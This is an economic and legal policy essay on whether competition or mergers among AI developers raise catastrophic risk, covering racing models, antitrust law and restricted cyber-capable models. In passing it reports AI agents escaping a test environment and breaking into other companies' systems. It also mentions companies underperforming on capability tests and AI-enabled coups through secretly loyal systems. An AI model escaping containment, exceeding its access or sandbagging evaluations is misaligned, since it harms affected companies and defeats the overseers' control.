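A merger of two developers therefore gives the company more reason to avoid a catastrophe, but the company still ignores four-fifths of the harm. If the catastrophe cost $1,000 trillion, even the monopolist would count only half a percent of it, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The same limit applies if the law makes the company pay its victims. The people who run the company could also die in the catastrophe, but that is true however many developers there are.

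Under Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule, even a careful monopolist could be dangerous. It advances until the chance of disaster in the next month exceeds the percentage by which that month's progress would raise its profits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that progress raises a monopolist's profits by 4 percent a month and each of two rivals' profits by 5 percent, because the rivals are also trying to win each other's customers. If the monthly chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points each month, the monopolist stops after 20 months, having run a 33 percent risk of disaster. The rivals stop after at most 25 months, having run a risk of up to 46 percent. The monopoly is safer, but few people outside the company would accept a one in three chance of disaster in exchange for its profits.

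According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Each of these weakens internalisation. For example, a developer may not expect a disaster to destroy its business if it thinks nobody will trace the disaster to it.

Vipra and Korinek also describe ways a monopoly could increase the risk. Its profits could fund faster progress, and as a very large buyer it could pay less for chips and researchers than several competing developers would. It would also have more money and more reason to lobby against strict safety rules. They therefore want governments to keep the market open to new developers and to regulate safety the way they regulate public utilities.

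### How competition can make AI safer

A customer who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can switch developers only if there is another one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using the same chatbot. The businesses pay for accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer, and can do their own extra safety training. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from the others.

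In the model, however, the developer itself may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy also limits the model to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and expressly excludes catastrophes. The model gives more support to competition between the businesses that use AI than to competition between frontier developers.

Rivals also have a reason to find each other's faults. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own Claude models did. A merged company could run the same tests, but it would have less reason to publish embarrassing results.

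Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated market to have shared weaknesses. An attacker who tampered with one model's training data, for example, could affect every business that builds on it. As with theft and outages in the national security debate, having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will have a failure, but less likely that all of them will at once.

Having several developers is safer if the danger is a failure that stops hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time, because those using a different developer's system can keep working. Having a single developer is safer if one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, as it would be if an AI system escaped human control or helped someone release a deadly virus. Most arguments about catastrophe concern the second kind of danger.

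In September 2026 the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that competition mitigates the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. On the same occasion she raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, and she did not present competition as a substitute for regulation. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that she also warned that month about the concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to spot problems with AI quickly.

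In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that relentless competition was pushing AI companies to relax their efforts to keep control of their systems (Cyprus News Agency, *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ*, 2026). The two commissioners could both be right, because competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while weakening the precautions that protect everyone else.

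### Banks, hospitals and airlines

Banking is the closest comparison to internalisation, because a bank's failure hurts people who have no stake in it. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) studied 85 large US bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, when states were letting more banks compete. It used the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of market power. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. The explanation is that a bank expecting high future profits has more to lose if it fails.

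Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. In their model, banks with little competition charge more for loans, and borrowers who pay more take bigger gambles. The banks' loans are then riskier even if the banks want to be careful. In 2006, they and Jalal tested this using data on about 2,500 US banks from 2003 and on banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004. Banks in more competitive markets were less likely to fail. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed how both effects can operate at once, so that adding competitors to a monopoly makes banks safer at first and then riskier as their profits shrink.

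Keeley's explanation could apply to AI developers, whose value lies mostly in future profits. But the warning in Boyd and De Nicolò could apply too. If a merged developer charged more for a well-protected model, some customers would switch to cheap models with weaker safeguards.

The effect of competition on quality depends heavily on what customers can see, as English hospitals showed in the 1990s. Hospitals then competed for contracts on price, and the government did not publish death rates until 1999. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) found that hospitals facing more competition had slightly higher death rates after heart attacks. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition had shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, at the expense of quality, which buyers could not.

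England brought back hospital competition in 2006, this time with fixed prices and more public information. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared trends before and after the change and found that death rates from heart attacks fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher. The US federal programme for older patients also sets prices. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) found that in 1991, heart attack patients in that programme were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year in the most concentrated areas than in the least concentrated.

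Frontier AI looks more like English hospitals in the 1990s. Customers can easily compare prices, speed and test scores, but they have little idea how well a developer would control a dangerous model. Better public information about safety could help, as it may have done in England, but only with dangers that customers want to avoid for themselves. A patient who chooses a bad hospital bears the consequences, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in choosing the developer.

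Research on airlines suggests that a company's finances can affect its safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating profits of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later safety records. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the study. This supports allowing a merger that rescues a developer that can't afford safety work. But US accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 and competition increased. The government continued to inspect aircraft and investigate crashes during this period.

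Drug companies also compete hard to be first, yet they rarely lower safety standards to get there. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability and the strong preference of doctors and patients for proven medicines, and notes that AI largely lacks such protections. These comparisons suggest that the effect of competition depends heavily on the surrounding rules. They can inform a judgement about whether competition raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, but not by how much, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

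### Release pressure at AI companies

There is limited direct evidence that competition has reduced safety testing at AI companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to examine the later o3 model. The people interviewed blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

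This fits the racing models, since OpenAI had a clear lead when it tested GPT-4 but had close rivals by 2025. It doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because automated tests can save time and the company had also become more commercial in those two years.

The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to adjust them only after confirming that the danger had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful rival, which is how a race to the bottom would work.

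By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". These people know the companies well, although a petition asking for government action naturally emphasises what companies cannot do themselves. A developer can stop for a while, as OpenAI did that month when it paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

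### From the number of developers to a particular merger

A merger can change the risk of catastrophe from the merging companies and from other developers. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then 4.9 percent. If two merge and the combined company is as safe as each was before, that chance falls to 3.9 percent. If the other three don't change, the merger lowers the risk as long as the combined company is less than about twice as dangerous as either of the original two. But if the combined company's risk is 1 percent and the other three each become a third more dangerous as they struggle to catch up, the overall chance returns to 4.9 percent.

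This calculation treats every developer as a separate source of danger. If the danger comes only from the first company to reach some level of capability, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the merger helps only if it makes the likely winner more careful. A merged company with twice the chips might also reach that level sooner. A merger of two American developers would leave the Chinese ones in the race. Axios reports that US developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, so a merged American company could face nearly as much pressure to move quickly as before.

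The case for a merger on safety grounds is therefore strongest when the merging companies are each other's closest rivals and nobody else is near them. Such mergers would also harm customers most. In Gan's model, a government could reduce risk by almost as much without a merger. Requiring three developers to devote 25 percent of their computing to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while going from three developers to two lowers it to 53 percent. The three developers in the model respond to the requirement by putting all their remaining computing into capability research and leaving none for customers. No real company could do that for long, so the requirement might well work better in practice than in the model.

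## Whether concentrated capability is a harm in itself

A merger of AI developers could lower prices, leave the risk of accidents unchanged, and still put a dangerous ability under one company's control. Some people would count that as a harm even before the company misused the ability. Their argument has three premises: some AI capabilities give the holder power over other people, fewer holders means fewer checks on that power, and the power is hard to take away later. All three would have to be true for an authority to object on this ground alone. If the third were false, for example, the authority could approve the merger and act when something went wrong.

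### Power, checks and reversal

Cyber capability is the clearest support for the first premise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in early 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company that kept such flaws secret could use them to break into ministries, banks and its own competitors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can disable a country's military and may also give the attacker control of its weapons.

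How much power this gives depends on the target's defences. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, but, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, nobody was defending the network.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government, or to stay in office illegally, normally needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, who can block the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, their refusal would matter much less. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems built to obey one leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to capabilities that would help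 in a coup.

Mergers most directly affect exclusive access. If a group of plotters controlled one of five leading developers, the other four could help the government detect hacking or test the first company's models for hidden loyalties. Each merger leaves fewer companies able to do this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to states, companies and branches of government, writing that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Their co-authors include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

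The third premise depends on how fast AI improves. If every developer's research capacity doubles every six months, a developer six months behind has half the leader's capacity. If progress speeds up until capacity doubles every month, the same delay is six doublings, which leaves the follower with one sixty-fourth of the leader's capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a small lead could grow this way even if both sides followed the same path, and that the leader might turn it into permanent dominance. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over AI research completely and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

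On present evidence, this premise is the weakest of the three. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many others to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Such a short lead would rarely give anyone lasting dominance, though a few months might be enough to install backdoors in other people's computers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a more sceptical analysis, asks anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. A merger authority could reasonably ask the same. Courts, elections and employees willing to resign would still exist after a merger of two developers that mainly sold chatbots and coding tools. These checks would offer less protection if the merged company's models already did much of the work of an army or a civil service.

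### The danger of more holders

Each additional company with a frontier AI capability could misuse it or have it stolen. Open-source models are the extreme case, because anyone can hold a copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. Vipra and Korinek accept that these models reduce concentration but warn that malicious actors can abuse them.

A single owner can lose control of who uses its model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They succeeded partly because one of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). A merger would not have prevented this, since only one company owned the model. An authority worried about leaks would need to know how many people can reach a model as well as how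 many companies own one.

A simple calculation shows when more holders are safer. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance every year of becoming the base for an attempt to seize power, and each of the others independently has a chance q of stopping it. With n developers, the yearly chance of a successful seizure is approximately

n × 1% × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

| Developers | Each rival stops 20% of attempts | Each rival stops 50% | Each rival stops 80% |
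|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A merger from three developers to two more than triples the risk if rivals are good at stopping each other, but lowers it if they are bad at it, because the merger then removes a possible abuser and hardly weakens the checks. The figures are invented, but they show that the main disagreement is over how well rivals can stop each other. A second developer can be a strong check in cybersecurity, where its model can find and fix flaws before an attacker uses them, but it could do much less about a virus that someone had already released. Chan and colleagues suggest that wider access could help preserve checks on power, and that gains in capability could improve stability in fields that favour the defender.

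The calculation leaves out the danger that people who used AI to seize power might then lose control of it. This danger exists however many developers there are. Such people would have to trust the AI with work that humans might refuse to do, and would probably remove the humans who could correct it.

A merger's effect on power can also conflict with its effect on racing. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, observes that a government wanting slower progress might favour a more concentrated industry, which would raise concerns about power. A merger could therefore reduce the chance of an accident but increase the chance of a coup, and an authority would have to estimate both.

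### A merger that market shares would miss

Suppose five developers have 40, 30, 14, 12 and 4 percent of sales, which gives an HHI of 2,856. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by 2 × 12 × 4 = 96 points, just under the 100-point trigger in the 2023 US guidelines. The merged company's 16 percent share is also well below the guidelines' 30 percent threshold. But those two developers may be the only ones with a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The merger would then leave only one company with that capability, and an HHI based on the capability instead of sales, with equal shares for each holder, would rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

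Market shares can also make this kind of harm look larger than it is. A merger of the developers with 30 and 14 percent would add 840 points, but the same two companies would still have the cyber capability.

The ordinary test could catch the first merger if both small developers sold their cyber models to security teams. Officials would define a narrow market for such models and find that the merger would remove customers' only alternative. The test is much harder to apply if one developer uses its model only internally and the other lends its model to a few partners, because officials would have no sales to count and might have no price to study. They might not even know that the internal model existed. Chan and colleagues report that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report.

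A model can affect an industry before it has any sales. In a draft post accidentally made public in March 2026, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in seven security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent after the news, according to Fortune (2026). Vipra and Korinek's figures for 2023, which compared developers by chatbot visits and company valuation, would have been a poor guide to who had such a model.

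### Measuring capability

Computing power is the easiest alternative to count. Aguirre focuses on it because governments can measure and restrict it more readily than data or algorithms. But a developer could rent chips from a cloud company or put them in a joint venture, and the chips would then count toward another company's total.

The measure also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. A developer with 10,000 chips could then match what today's leader can do now without buying any more, although the leader would probably have advanced by then. A count of chips also doesn't show what a model can do. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find software flaws. Mosk explains that the ability emerged as the model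 became better at reasoning about code and working on its own.

Test results are a closer measure of the ability that matters. ExploitBench measures how well models can write working attacks on software flaws. By Mosk's figures, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Officials should not convert such scores into shares, because these two would become 58 and 42 percent, which suggests a close contest even if only the first model can take over a network. A threshold would work better, such as completing the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, but officials would have to decide whether one success in ten attempts was enough to meet it.

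Companies that wanted to merge would have a reason to score badly on capability tests. They could submit a model with its safeguards on, give it too little computing time, or train it to fail at certain tasks. Documents written before anyone planned the merger would be harder to manipulate, and Anthropic's draft post is a good example of what officials might look for.

Results from different developers may not be comparable either. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, but adds that each company's models faced different tasks. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent when tested without safeguards, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 percent. An authority that had treated the Mythos line as a separate class of capability would soon have had to revise that classification.

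Officials could instead ask who controls the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model and refuse access to everyone else. A company could evade this measure by licensing another company's weights, much as Microsoft obtained Inflection's technology without buying Inflection. The measure would also become wrong as soon as the weights were stolen or openly released.

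We also can't infer much about what each user can do from who controls the weights. Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that intervene in some risky tasks, so the scarce resource is permission to use the model without them.

All these measures could become outdated during a single case, because a major US merger investigation lasts about as long as the longest time Anthropic forecasts other companies will need to catch up. The fact that few companies have a capability is therefore a good reason to investigate a merger but a poor basis for presuming it unlawful. Officials could then ask how soon another developer would have the capability and what the merged company could do before then.

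### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is a hard case because one company decided who could use a powerful capability and had a good reason to refuse most people. On 7 April 2026 it offered the model for defensive security work to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part, because Anthropic's terms already excluded them.

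The security reason was that attackers could use the model as easily as defenders. Anthropic expected similar models to spread quickly and wanted the makers of widely used software to fix its flaws first. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

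Mosk's study suggests that the programme helped its members find flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access, members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while fixing reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch.

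The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because disclosures rose while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws and later 14 of 2,800, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. It is weaker evidence that the programme prevented attacks, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

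The programme also led independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, to search more in non-members' software. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This gave non-members some indirect help, but Mosk still concludes that restricted access created a gap in software security between companies in different countries.

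Singh argues in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that Project Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. Competing members were to share technical information and best practices. Members could also protect their products before their rivals could. For example, Google could secure its browser while competitors waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security companies lacked. Singh found the selection criteria unclear, noting that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were absent. Singh wants the companies to ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion, which the department gave quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

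The complaint about information sharing is stronger than the one about exclusion. An illegal boycott generally requires several companies to agree on whom to shut out, but Mosk reports that Anthropic chose the members, and US law usually lets a single company choose its customers. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and government testers confirmed the model's lead. This evidence makes it hard to believe the critics Singh mentions, who suspected that the claims of danger were a marketing gimmick.

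Even if the programme was legal, it gave a private company unusual power over other people's security. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reports that in April, European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European financial institution with access. According to Banking Exchange, the European Commission looked for a way to let European banks and companies test their systems with the model. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that no African organisation had access and that no African government could change this through its own policies. It warns that when such models spread, attackers could benefit before poorly funded defenders do. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, had a similar worry about poorer countries' dependence on AI resources in rich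 ones.

OpenAI responded to the Europeans by offering their banks GPT-5.5 to test their systems and simulate attacks, which is the best evidence from this episode that a second holder matters. Payment Expert (2026) describes that model as a close replacement for Mythos, although the ExploitBench scores suggest a substantial gap. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been one company, the banks might have had no comparable alternative. OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so a merged company would have decided alone who qualified for both sets of models. The US government could still have overruled the merged company, as it overruled Anthropic by restricting its newest models in June 2026, but European and African governments had no such power. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's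 banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders asked the US government to reverse that restriction.

An authority that approved such a merger could require the new company to publish its criteria for access, apply them equally to competitors and let rejected applicants appeal. Vipra and Korinek's plan for utility-style regulation includes equal access. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. In October 2026 it opened a three-level access scheme that security teams can apply to join, and it had earlier suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

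Equal access would help defenders that might otherwise be shut out, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak or misuse the model. It also would not limit what the merged company did with its own unrestricted copy. To guard against abuse of that copy, a government would need either inspectors inside the company or a second developer whose model was good enough to detect the abuse.

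## Whether developers could coordinate on safety without merging

Two developers that want to merge might promise to test each other's models, pool their safety researchers and stop rushing to release first. A merger authority normally counts such benefits only if the companies could not achieve them in a way that restricts competition less. Many safety claims therefore depend on what competitors may lawfully do together without merging. In the United States, they can share a good deal of safety research at modest legal risk. An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier, but in 2026 the leading developers discussed it more than any other kind of cooperation.

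### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot offer a justification. Price-fixing is one, and an agreement to limit output is usually another. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be promising each other to stop developing and releasing products.

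Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could argue more narrowly that a pause improves the product because customers will buy more AI if they trust it. Like the consumer welfare standard, that argument leaves out people who buy nothing from the developers, such as the clinics' patients in the extortion example.

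A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays triple damages, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole amount from any one member of the conspiracy. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies favor the arrangement. Felstead thinks the risk of such suits deters companies from cooperating in ways a court might well allow.

### Routes short of a merger

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
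|---|---|---|
| Shared testing and information exchange | Technical findings about safety, in most cases | Talk about release dates, prices or training plans |
| Research joint venture under the 1984 Act described below | Joint research, with lower damages | Limits on output or on members' own research |
| Business review letter | The plan described in the letter, from a Justice Department suit | The same plan, from suits by customers and states |
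| Standards body | Open technical standards | Member companies that rig a standard |
| Government-led agreement | Conduct that a statute requires or authorises | Conduct that officials merely encourage |
| OpenAI's charter pledge | OpenAI's own decision to stop competing | The terms on which it helps a competitor |

Developers already coordinate on safety without merging. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that six companies also exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but have published few details.

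The antitrust risk depends on what the companies tell each other. If a developer warns its competitors that a new model helped testers design a pathogen, they learn something about safety. If the developer adds that it will hold the model back until March, its competitors also learn that they can delay their own releases without losing customers. A lawyer or an independent laboratory could pass on the warning and remove the date. For cybersecurity, Congress in 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they share signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. Felstead sees some merit in the view that this exemption already covers part of what AI developers want to share, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

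A joint venture lets developers do research together as well as exchange results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, guarantees that courts will judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the federal agencies, they also owe only actual damages, rather than triple, when they lose a case. For example, if a joint testing project illegally cost 20 million subscribers $15 each, the members would owe $300 million instead of $900 million. But Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes limits on members' research outside the venture, unless they need those limits to protect each other's trade secrets. Two developers could therefore build a shared test for dangerous capabilities under the Act, but it would not protect a promise to stop training any model that failed.

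Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. They have to describe the plan in detail, so officials can object to parts of it before anyone acts. The department can later change its position, and the letter does not bind customers, state governments or courts. In practice, it protects companies best against a suit by the federal government, the only potential plaintiff that has already reviewed the plan.

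Standards bodies, which work in the open and usually let smaller companies take part, could write a common test for model safety or a format for reporting incidents. Since 2004 these bodies have had the same protection from triple damages as research ventures, but their members have not, for good reason. In the 1980s steel producers packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code, and the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against one of them. A large AI developer could do something similar by supporting a safety test that only a company with its own huge computing capacity could run.

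A statute would protect developers most completely, because if Congress required them to stop training when a model reached a dangerous capability, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. For emergencies, the Defense Production Act already lets officials sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, who then have a defence to antitrust suits over what they do under it. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The Act might also cover a pause in AI training if officials could connect the pause to protecting critical infrastructure, but nobody has tested that.

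Informal encouragement from officials does not give developers a defence under antitrust law. In 1940, the US Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not excuse oil companies' scheme to raise petrol prices.

### Pauses and OpenAI's pledge

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed plan for a pause. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

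Felstead compares three versions of this plan:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement, but each developer may fear that the others will carry on.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
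- The developers sign an agreement with each other. This is the most credible version and the most likely to be illegal per se.

A developer will stop more readily if its competitors have promised to stop, must let inspectors in, and must pay a penalty for cheating. But a plaintiff would use those same clauses to prove that an agreement existed and what it required.

OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But Felstead notes that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and OpenAI plans to settle the details "in case-by-case agreements". A court could treat such an agreement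 as an illegal restriction of output.

For customers, the result could be close to a merger. If there were five leading developers and OpenAI kept its pledge, four would remain, and one of them would have OpenAI's help. If OpenAI contributed its models and most of its researchers, an authority could also treat the arrangement as an acquisition, as the CMA did when Microsoft hired Inflection's team. The pledge has not yet raised these problems because OpenAI has not defined which projects qualify or how to measure their chance of success.

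### The 2026 pacing debate

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow or halt its own work for a time if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this in an essay, which Felstead discusses, on AI systems that can build their own successors. It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would only change who led. An open letter in 2023 had asked every developer to stop for six months, and none did.

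In July two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, introduced a bill to exempt some safety coordination from antitrust law. The request for an exemption became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

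Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei accepted that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He argued that the government would not have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

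Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. On 15 September, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver and compared the work to airlines sharing safety information.

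That day FTC chairman Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the matter. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

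Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all US subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through their executives' public exchange on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Their lead lawyer argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

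The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives can support the same essay for their own reasons. They will then have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result. Public statements can still support a claim. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers pursue a case against four large US airlines that had allegedly coordinated limits on seats, partly through comments to investors and at conferences. Lehane's account may help the subscribers more than the essay does, since it describes weeks of private work between competitors. It will not help much if they discussed only test methods, but the companies could be in serious trouble if they discussed when to release models.

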